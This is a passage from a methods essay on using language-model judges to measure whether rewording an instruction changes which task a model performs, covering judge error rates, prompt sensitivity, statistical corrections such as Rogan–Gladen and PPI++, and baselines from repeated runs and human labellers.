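Giving reasons also raised accuracy. For single requirements, GPT-4.1 rose from 75.5 to 82.2 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B from 69.0 to 77.4. This seems to conflict with LLMBar, where a written explanation lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the Neighbor pairs by 3.7 points. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations were often even more biased towards the polished output than choices made without an explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges usually became less consistent without written reasoning, but on hard cases some of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

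One plausible explanation is that the questions differ. A judge asked "Which output is better?" can find many reasons to favour the well-written text, whereas one asked "Does the response name a duration for each destination?" has to check the text. Newer models are also better at reasoning. If the form of the question matters, a judge naming a task should benefit from citing its evidence first, as in the sample question above.

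Some types of requirement gave judges more trouble than others. Pan and colleagues single out five, including task completion, topic scope and format structure. These are the accuracies in per cent of four judges, over easy and hard cases together:

| Type of requirement | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Topic scope | 72.9 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
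| Format structure | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| All types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

On task completion, o3-mini scored 9 points below its overall accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b scored slightly above its own. The names of the requirement types can mislead a reader interested in task substitution. "Topic scope" means staying on a subject, such as Greek mythology, not how much of the input a model works on. "Task completion" means success at the task, such as changing every "God only knows" to "Nobody knows". A model that missed one instance and a model that wrote an essay about the song would both fail this requirement. The task completion figures therefore suggest that judges have trouble deciding whether a task is finished, which is a different and probably harder question than which task the model performed.

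Format structure is the easiest of these weaknesses to avoid, because a program can check most formats exactly.

### Different judges on the same outputs

Two judges with similar accuracy can give very different scores if one tends to answer yes when unsure and the other no. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses by Qwen2.5-7B on CFBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints. When the judges checked all the constraints at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55 per cent and GPT-4o gave it 80 per cent. When they checked one constraint at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62 to 74 per cent.

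Nobody had labelled these responses by hand, so the comparison can't show which judge was closest to the truth. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4o on the hard cases, which supports the lower score, but the better method gave no score as low as 55 per cent, so GPT-5.1 may have been too strict at first. Either way, a 25-point difference is larger than most of the drops that paraphrase experiments report. If a researcher used one judge for responses to the original wording and another for responses to the paraphrase, the change of judge alone could look like a change of task.

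Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same pattern in recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Ten judges, given the correct answers, marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average. But the share of their errors that were wrong answers accepted as correct, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models.

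At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 mistakes in 600 answers, so moving 56 per cent of them from one side to the other affects only about 12 answers. The judges' job was also easy, because they only had to compare an answer with the correct one. Nobody can supply a correct answer to "Which task is this?" in advance, so judges will probably make more mistakes on that question, and a difference in leniency would then have a larger effect on *p*. The reference labels came mostly from the judges' own majority verdicts, which may make all ten judges look a little more accurate than they were.

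Agreement between people sets a reasonable target for a judge. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and judge models decided whether responses to 101 professional tasks met particular criteria. Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.59. The average kappa between judge and experts was 0.60 for o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So a judge can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but not every judge does, and the only way to find out is to test the judge against human labels. Running a second judge on a sample also helps, because the outputs on which the two judges disagree are the ones most worth reading.

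### Testing a judge on naming the task

In LLMBar, a judge picks the better of two outputs, and Pan and colleagues have a judge decide whether a response meets a requirement. Neither evaluation requires the judge to name the task an output performs, so their scores can't serve as error rates for task labels.

Naming the task could well be easier. GPT-4 may have correctly identified the formula as a general explanation and still chosen it over the number 96. Adding rules improved its choices, which supports this view, because the rules changed the criteria for choosing and gave no new information about either output. But naming has difficulties that these tests lack, because the judge has to choose among several tasks instead of answering yes or no, and some outputs will be bad attempts that hardly resemble what was requested.

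With a few changes, LLMBar's materials would make a more direct test. A researcher could show the judge one output at a time, with the two instructions *I* and *I′* in random order, and ask which instruction the output is an attempt to answer. Each output's source is known, so only outputs that could answer both instructions would need labels. The researcher should also restore the original versions of the answers that Zeng and colleagues corrected. In the cube example, a judge that separates which task was performed from how well it was performed would match the wrong answer, 144, to the instruction to calculate the area, and the formula to the question about how to calculate it. A judge that matched the correct answer, 96, to the instruction to calculate the area but didn't match 144 to it would be letting correctness affect its decision about the task.

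## How a judge's own errors distort the measured shift

Even a judge that could match every output to its instruction would still be a language model, and its verdicts may depend on wording. Paraphrase experiments exist because language models react differently to different wordings, so using a language model to measure that effect is somewhat circular.

If the shop uses the same judge prompt for every output, the wording of that prompt can make both off-task rates too high or too low, but it can't by itself create a difference between the original instruction and the paraphrase. The greater danger is that the judge makes more mistakes on outputs from one wording than on outputs from the other, because part of the measured shift then comes from the judge. Showing the judge the paraphrase when it grades the paraphrase's outputs carries the same risk, since the judge's prompt then differs between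 the conditions.

### Judges asked the same question in other words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items from human-labelled datasets. The judges decided whether statements were factually correct, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, or picked the passage more relevant to a query or the response that people preferred. Each item paired the same text with two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

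A judge can also contradict itself on an identical prompt, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each instruction twice and calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

| Judgment | Average cost, in percentage points | Judges included |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 19 |
| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 7.4 | 19 |
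| Factual correctness | 5.7 | 24 |
| Preferred response | 4.5 | 20 |
| More relevant passage | 3.4 | 24 |

Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss the researchers considered meaningful.

The averages leave out any judge that agreed with itself less than 90 per cent of the time on a task, because a noisy judge can look stable by this measure. On coherence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model always repeated its rating when the prompt was identical, but changed 33 per cent of its ratings when the wording changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 38 per cent when the wording changed, but it also changed 33 per cent on identical prompts, so its measured shift was only 5 points.

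Most disagreements about coherence were differences of one point on the scale. A question about the task has more possible answers than a yes-or-no question, but labels such as "summary" and "reply" don't form a scale. The effect of rewording it may therefore fall between the effects for factual correctness and coherence, though nobody has measured it here.

These figures are counts of changed verdicts, which can overstate the change in an off-task rate. If rewording the judge prompt changes 6 labels in 100, the rate moves by at most 6 points, and it doesn't move at all if 3 labels change in each direction.

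Nobody independently checked for this release that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version in which one instruction asked the reverse question, so a judge that correctly answered YES to one and NO to the other counted as contradicting itself.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They took judge prompts from published evaluation methods, had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each, and ran all five versions on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. With 12 datasets, this made 825 combinations of data, judgment, model and prompt. The table shows how well the five wordings agreed, using a form of kappa for more than two labellers and averaging over the models.

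| Judgment | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 |
| Whether two texts have the same content | 1–5 | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is specific | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | Yes or no | 0.31 |
| How good an open-ended response is | 1–10 | 0.28 |
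| Whether a reply is of good quality | Yes or no | 0.26 |

When the models judged the same items five times with an identical prompt, kappa was 0.89. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. Kappa averages 0.40 over the judgments in the table, though the paper's text gives an overall figure of 0.24, which may also count disagreement between models.

Judgments that a judge can check against a text were the most stable. Naming a task is probably somewhat similar, since an opening like "Dear Ms Hale" is definite evidence of a letter. Yes-or-no judgments had a lower kappa than most of the others, which seems to contradict JudgeSense, but kappa tends to be low when nearly every reply deserves the same answer. Subasic and colleagues also found that the raw verdicts were identical more often for yes-or-no judgments (32 per cent, against 14 per cent for the rest).

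Some of the disagreement may come from prompts that don't mean exactly the same thing. Three people rated whether pairs of the judge prompts required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. In one printed pair, one prompt asks whether a reply is understandable and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A reply full of long sentences could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could correctly answer yes to the first and no to the second. But the people working from these prompts agreed far more than the models did, so differences in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

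Running one judge prompt many times doesn't remove the effect of its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared responses to ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts on two or three questions.

A vote across several wordings is more promising. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts matched human scores best when they kept only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed. On one dataset the correlation was 0.63, against 0.54 for the average of all wordings. But this method drops the hardest items, which may account for some of the gain. In a paraphrase experiment, it would also bias the comparison if one paraphrase produced more ambiguous outputs, so it is better to send those outputs to a person than to discard them.

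### Telling the two prompts apart

In a paraphrase experiment with a judge, both the generation prompt, which the tested model receives, and the judge prompt could affect the result. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the two prompts separately. The tested models received an image and a short description of a social situation, then explained step by step whether someone had acted wrongly. A judge checked the explanations for skipped steps, contradictions and invented details.

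In a test of the generation prompt, GPT-5.2 received three versions of its instruction, with 50 situations each, while the judge prompt stayed fixed. The judge found errors in 23 per cent of explanations under the original version, 26 per cent under a paraphrase, and 19 per cent under a version that told the model to use only visible or stated facts.

The judge prompt was tested on a fixed set of explanations with deliberately planted errors, so the correct labels were known. All figures are percentages.

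| Judge prompt | Error-free explanations flagged | Skipped steps caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if there is a factual or logical error | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Also says to look for skipped steps | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Changing the generation prompt moved the judged error rate by at most 7 points, whereas changing the judge prompt led to a 59-point change in the share of skipped steps the judge caught. The judge prompts differed in how much help they gave the judge, so the 59-point change is not an effect of wording alone.

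The false alarms also cast doubt on the other experiment, which used the judge prompt with definitions. With that prompt, the judge flagged 20 per cent of error-free explanations, so it might have flagged about 20 per cent of GPT-5.2's explanations even if they contained no errors. It flagged 19 to 26 per cent of them. Errors may persist under all three generation prompts, as Park and colleagues conclude, but these rates are weak evidence for that unless the judge raises fewer false alarms on GPT-5.2's explanations than on the ones with known labels.

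The shop could go one step further and run every combination of the two prompts. Suppose it gets these off-task rates:

| | Judge prompt A | Judge prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 10% | 17% |
| Reworded instruction | 25% | 32% |

The rewording adds 15 points with either judge prompt, and judge prompt B adds 7 points with either instruction. If prompt B had given 17 and 19 per cent, the size of the shift would depend on the judge prompt, and someone would have to read the outputs that the two prompts labelled differently. The extra column requires a second round of judging but no new outputs from the tested model.

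Two judge prompts can share a mistake, so a shift that appears under both may still be wrong. Error rates measured for one prompt also don't apply to the other. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that a fully reworded judge prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument and needs its own test.

### Outputs that change the judge's error rates

Rewording an instruction can change the layout, length or phrasing of the outputs even when the model still performs the same task. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, alters the responses while keeping the judge prompt fixed to test whether such changes affect a judge.

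*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of its benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, require a yes-or-no verdict on safety, which makes them the most relevant to classifying outputs. The table gives the average accuracy of the four judges in per cent.

| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
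|---|---|---|
| None, judged repeatedly | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Spacing or indentation, three versions | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 |
| Paraphrased | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Made longer | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Rewritten so that the right verdict is reversed | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. Their results support this on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing disturbs judges more. They started from only ten responses per benchmark, so neither pattern is well established. Still, the results suggest that a judge's accuracy can change when nothing relevant to the verdict has changed.

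They also tested judges on 32 records of an agent's actions, half of which contained a rule violation. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 81 per cent right. But Opus missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one clean record, while Gemini missed two and wrongly flagged four. An experimenter therefore needs to know the rate of each kind of error, not just the accuracy, to correct an observed rate.

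### Correcting the observed rate

Doctors have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

For the shop, let *q* be the off-task rate that the judge reports. *Se*, or sensitivity, is the share of real substitutions that the judge catches, and *Sp*, or specificity, is the share of on-task outputs that it passes. To keep the example simple, suppose the model never refuses, so every off-task output is a substitution. If the true off-task rate is *r*, the judge flags a share *Se* of the substitutions and a share 1 − *Sp* of everything else:

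q = Se·r + (1 − Sp)·(1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

r = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose *Se* is 0.80 and *Sp* is 0.92, and the judge reports off-task rates of 10 per cent under the original wording and 25 per cent under the paraphrase. The true rates are then

(0.10 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.72 = 2.8 per cent

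(0.25 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.72 = 23.6 per cent

The reported shift is 15 points, but the true shift is about 21. The reason is easier to see in counts per thousand outputs. The right-hand column shows what happens if *Sp* is only 0.80 on outputs from the paraphrase.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Original wording | Paraphrase, Sp = 0.92 | Paraphrase, Sp = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real substitutions | 28 | 236 | 83 |
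| Substitutions flagged | 22 | 189 | 67 |
| On-task outputs wrongly flagged | 78 | 61 | 183 |
| All outputs flagged | 100 | 250 | 250 |

Under the original wording, 78 of the 100 flagged outputs are false alarms. False alarms outnumber missed substitutions whenever the true off-task rate is below (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), which here is 0.08/0.28, or about 29 per cent. This judge therefore overstates off-task rates below that threshold and understates rates above it.

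If the judge's error rates are the same under both wordings, the reported shift is the true shift multiplied by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. The judge's errors make the shift look smaller, but on average they don't create one or reverse its direction.

That reassurance does not hold when the error rates differ. Suppose the paraphrase leads the model to write its summaries in the second person ("You received two broken kettles and want a refund"), and the judge mistakes some of them for replies to Ms Hale. If this lowers *Sp* to 0.80, the true rate under the paraphrase is (0.25 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60, or 8.3 per cent, so the shift is less than 6 points rather than 21. Even if the true rate had stayed at 2.8 per cent, the rate reported by the judge would have risen from 10 to about 22 per cent, and nearly all of that 22 per cent would have been good summaries mistaken for replies.

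These errors also affect how a drop in accuracy is divided between *p* and *c*. A summary that the judge wrongly labels a reply lowers *p* and is excluded from the outputs used to calculate *c*.

The correction gives a negative rate when *q* is below 1 − *Sp*, and researchers usually replace that rate with zero. A negative rate often means that they don't know *Sp* well enough. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the estimate of *Sp* for one dataset rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also can't recover missed defects when the judge flags nothing, because *q* is then zero and the corrected rate can't be above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

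### Measuring the error rates for each wording

Human labels avoid the circularity because they don't come from a language model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* justifies its use of a judge similarly, by checking the judge against human labels and reporting the remaining error. It also acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which pulls their answers towards that verdict. The shop's labellers should see neither the judge's label nor which wording produced the output.

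*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's errors once and using them for every condition can give badly wrong results. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive difference means Gemma was more accurate.

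| Estimate | Difference, in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels and judge's verdicts combined, separately for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

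Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the estimate worse but still gave a fairly narrow interval. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers (*Se* + *Sp* − 1 was 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09), so no single pair of error rates could describe both. With separate rates, the interval was no longer misleadingly narrow, but the judge was so close to guessing on Gemma's answers that the interval was too wide to be useful. Fiedler compared two models under one wording, but the same arithmetic applies to one model under two wordings.

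Sharing error rates can be unsafe even when a check finds no clear difference between them. In mathematics, the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction estimated the difference in their accuracy at −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0, when the true difference was 0.3. The shop should therefore label a separate sample for each wording.

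How large the samples must be follows from the variance of the corrected rate, which Lee and colleagues give as

Var(r) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of on-task outputs and substitutions in the human-labelled sample. The three terms in the numerator come from the uncertainty in *q*, *Sp* and *Se*. Dividing by the square of *Se* + *Sp* − 1 magnifies all three, so reaching the same precision takes far more human labels with a poor judge than with a good one.

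Suppose the judge labels 1,000 outputs under each wording, and people label another 200 chosen at random. Under the original wording, about 194 of those 200 will be on-task and only 6 will be substitutions, so *Se* is estimated from just 6 outputs. This adds little to the variance, because the *Se* term is multiplied by the square of a very low rate. About three quarters of the variance comes from *Sp*. A more precise estimate of *Se* would take much more labeling, since the shop would have to label about 3,600 random outputs to find 100 substitutions.

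The variance of the shift is roughly the sum of the variances for the two wordings, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of that variance to either side of the shift. With 200 human labels per wording, the corrected shift is 20.8 points, give or take 9.1, if *Sp* is 0.92 under both wordings. If *Sp* is 0.80 under the paraphrase, the shift is 5.6 points, give or take 11.8, so the shop can't tell whether there was any shift.

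However, the same human labels can give a better answer. Because the 200 outputs are a random sample, the share of substitutions among them is already an unbiased estimate of the true rate. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler used for the combined estimate in the biology table, starts from that share and adjusts it with the judge's labels:

r = human rate in the sample + λ·(judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

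If the judge flags a larger share of the 1,000 outputs than of the 200, the sample probably contained too few substitutions by chance, and the method raises the estimate. The weight λ is small when the judge is poor, so a bad judge does little damage. The expected results for the shop are:

| Method, with 200 human labels per wording | Shift if Sp is 0.92 under both | Shift if Sp is 0.80 under the paraphrase |
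|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 20.8 ± 9.1 | 5.6 ± 11.8 |
| Human labels alone | 20.8 ± 6.3 | 5.6 ± 4.5 |
| PPI++ | 20.8 ± 5.0 | 5.6 ± 4.2 |

These margins are only approximate because the samples contain so few substitutions, but their order is clear. The shop would do better to ignore the judge than to apply Rogan and Gladen's correction, which uses the human labels only to estimate *Se* and *Sp*, not to estimate the rate directly. Using PPI++ to combine the judge's labels with the human ones does help, though only slightly in the right-hand column.

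The older correction is still useful when the human-labelled outputs aren't a random sample, for instance because the shop deliberately collected extra substitutions. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased then, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is truly on-task. A rewording that changes the style of the outputs may break that condition, so the extra substitutions should still come from the wording being measured.

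In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points. That number is too low as a general guide, because the corrected rate in the example is exactly zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For the shop, 200 labels per wording are enough to confirm a shift of 20 points but barely enough to confirm one of 6. Halving the margins would take about four times as many human labels and judged outputs.

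Researchers can also use simulation instead of the variance formula to account for uncertainty in *Se* and *Sp* when estimating the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Among human-labelled pairs, the judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew a new random set of papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of *Se* and *Sp* from the range those counts allow and recalculating the corrected rate. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. In a paraphrase experiment, each draw should pick complaints and keep each complaint's outputs under both wordings together, because they are likely to be related.

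An experimenter without the labels for one wording can still calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be for its errors alone to explain the result. For the shop, the judge's errors would account for the whole 15-point shift if *Sp* fell from 0.92 under the original wording to about 0.77 under the paraphrase while *Se* stayed at 0.80. If people read 50 of the paraphrase's on-task outputs and the judge had passed 48 of them, an *Sp* as low as 0.77 would be very unlikely. *Catching One in Five* similarly recalculates the defect rate under several assumed values of *Sp* where it was never measured.

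## Showing that the rewording caused the shift

Even with an accurate judge, a difference in off-task rates between two wordings doesn't prove that the rewording caused it. In the shop's table of requested and performed tasks, 3 of 100 outputs were off-task under the original request for a summary, and 22 were under the reworded one. The model might vary that much from one run to the next, or the new wording might ask for something other than a summary. The shop might also have picked an unusual wording, in which case it would have learned little about rewording in general.

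### Repeating the same wording

Most models generate text partly at random, so they can perform different tasks on two runs of the same prompt. The control is to run the original wording more than once and compare the runs. Maiti and Chowdhury did this, but Romanou and colleagues did not. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison a null test. Two samples from one unchanged model should not differ, so any difference between them is noise.

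A model's answers to the same prompt can vary a lot between runs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtectionBench, 285 prompts in which a model chooses whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. In one, a dog stands in shallow water and an e-book reader has just fallen in. Each model answered every prompt four times. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, chose each option at least once on 8 per cent of prompts, while Qwen3.5-27B did so on 69 per cent. A researcher who ran Qwen3.5-27B once per wording would attribute to the rewording many changes that repeating the original prompt would also have produced.

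Both wordings need repeats, because a rewording can also make a model less consistent. For one complaint, let *a* be the chance of an off-task output under the original wording and *b* the chance under the new one. Averaged over complaints,

share that differ between wordings = average share that differ between repeats + average of (a − b)²

Suppose two runs of the original wording differ in whether the model was on-task for 4 of the 100 complaints, two runs of the new wording differ for 10, and one run of each wording differ for 21. Run-to-run variation alone would account for 7 of the 21, the average of 4 and 10. The other 14 come from a real change in the model's chances of being on-task.

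The shop should also run the two wordings over the same period, in mixed order, since a provider can update a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### A similarity figure without its baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured how much paraphrasing changes open-ended responses. They took 30 prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each. 42 models each wrote 20 responses to every version. The researchers scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

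Responses to an original prompt and responses to its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.781, which is 0.219 below 1. Responses to one unchanged prompt had an average similarity of only 0.821, so 0.179 of that gap exists without any paraphrasing. Paraphrasing might account for the remaining 0.04.

Jiang and colleagues take this small gap as a sign that models respond fairly consistently to paraphrases. Whether 0.04 is small depends on how far similarity could have fallen. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looks at pairs of responses from Jiang and colleagues' data that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. Similarity is therefore only about 0.10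 to 0.12 lower for responses with entirely different ideas than for repeats of one prompt, and 0.04 is more than a third of that difference. The comparison is rough because the two papers used somewhat different prompts and models.

The baseline of 0.821 also covers only responses to the original prompts. If responses to the same paraphrase were less similar to each other, say 0.75 on average, most of the 0.04 difference would reflect greater variety under the paraphrases rather than a shift in content. An average can also hide a few large changes. If seven paraphrases in eight had no effect and the eighth lowered similarity to 0.50, the average would still be 0.781.

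None of these figures shows which task the model performed, since a river metaphor and a thief metaphor both count as writing a metaphor. Similarity can also change when the ideas stay nearly the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for more original metaphors. With the most effective prompt, a measure of how widely the responses spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2, while the effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. For the shop, the useful baseline is the share of repeated runs in which the task label changes.

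### Checking that the wordings request the same task

Two wordings specify the same task only if the same outputs are acceptable under both for every input. Many studies check only that the correct answer hasn't changed. That may be enough for a study of accuracy, but two different tasks can have the same correct answer for a particular input. "Which department should handle this complaint?" and "Which department does the customer blame?" both give DELIVERY for Ms Hale's letter. The answers differ when a customer blames the drivers for a mistake on the bill.

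The two sets of acceptable outputs can also overlap without being equal. Any good answer to "Summarise this complaint in one sentence" is also a good answer to "Summarise this complaint", but the second request also allows a three-sentence answer. A labeller should therefore check whether an output that satisfies the first wording would satisfy the second, and vice versa. This is easier with a few inputs for which the likely tasks call for different outputs, like the letter about the bill.

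Labellers should judge each paraphrase independently and before anyone sees the model's outputs, so that no one is tempted to discard a paraphrase because it produced an awkward result. It is better to ask them separately about the meaning and the constraints than to ask for one overall verdict, since a paraphrase can keep the general sense of an instruction but lose its length limit.

ProtectionBench is a good recent example, partly because its prompts have no correct answers to compare. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep the physical facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards, moral rules or third options. Two judge models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with its original without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judge gave separate verdicts on whether the meaning was equivalent,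 whether the constraints were intact, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. Li, Chen and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any point, and repaired none, which left 262 prompts. The researchers read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no changes of meaning.

The last of the four questions is easy to overlook. A paraphrase that changes only a comma will pass any test of equivalence, and a set of such paraphrases would make every model look stable.

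The procedure has two weaknesses. GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models whose answers the researchers then compared, so a misreading of a rewrite could affect both its verdict and its answer. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the written answers to the paraphrases, while other judges had labelled the answers to the originals. This change probably did little harm here, because it is usually obvious whether an answer puts the dog or the e-book reader first. The first two judges of the original answers agreed on 99.3 per cent of those from models accessed through an API. For labels such as "summary" and "reply", it would be safer to use the same judges throughout.

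### What people do with the same wordings

Labellers who compare two instructions are predicting how readers would interpret them. A human baseline tests that prediction directly by giving each wording to a different group of people and observing what they do.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, ran such a comparison on two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. They used ten versions of each instruction. Some made small changes, such as a different conjunction, capital letters or typing errors. Others replaced the labels, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. Ten people recruited online labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Five open-weight models labelled the same texts 100 times per version. The human part of the study cost £2,400.

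For each text, the researchers compared the distribution of labels under a changed instruction with the distribution under the basic one, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The human figure was about the same whatever the change, with a standard deviation across the changes of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for models. For example, altering a conjunction in the offensiveness instruction gave 0.31 for people and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the models. The higher human average therefore doesn't show that people are more sensitive to wording.

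Li, Papay and Klinger suggest that the human figures are high because the samples are small, and they are very likely right. Two groups of ten people will disagree somewhat even under identical instructions. A second group given the unchanged instruction would have shown how much. Without one, 0.32 is as hard to interpret as 0.781 was without 0.821.

When synonyms replaced the emotion labels, the divergence rose to 0.44 for people and was also high for the models, at 0.35 to 0.48. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels produced a divergence of 0.32 for people, hardly more than the conjunction did, but between 0.18 and 0.48 for the models. New labels therefore seem to change the question for both people and models, while label order seems to affect mainly the models.

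In significance tests, 8 of 18 changed instructions, including the reversed order, altered the human answers at the 5 per cent level. About one would be expected by chance. But the tests may find too many effects, because they treat answers to different texts as independent even though each person labelled 20 texts under one instruction.

In the shop's case, a human baseline can show whether ordinary readers take a wording as a request for a summary. If most people who receive "Deal with this complaint in one sentence" write to Ms Hale, the model's letter isn't a failure to follow the instruction. If nearly all of them write summaries under both wordings and the model doesn't, it is hard to blame the wording. A baseline can't show why the model switched tasks. If people divide evenly over an instruction, the baseline shows only that the instruction is ambiguous.

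People must do the work themselves, which is becoming hard to guarantee. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the results as a baseline. The label study can't show how often people or models perform a different task, because the researchers discarded any model output from which they couldn't extract a requested label. A paraphrase experiment should keep such outputs and label them by task.

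### Counting wordings as well as outputs

Suppose the shop writes five rewordings that pass the equivalence check and runs each on the same 100 complaints. The off-task rates are 4, 5, 3, 30 and 8 per cent, an average of 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the original. If the shop treats the 500 outputs as independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on that average is about 2.6 points, so rewording clearly seems to raise the off-task rate.

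But one wording produced most of the effect, and another set of five might not include anything like it. For a claim about rewording in general, the sample is the five rates, one per wording. The margin is then about 14 points, so the average is compatible with no increase. Running 1,000 complaints per wording would cut the first margin to 0.8 points but barely change the second.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general formula for results that come in clusters. If *SE* is the ordinary standard error of an average over *n* scores *s*, then

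clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

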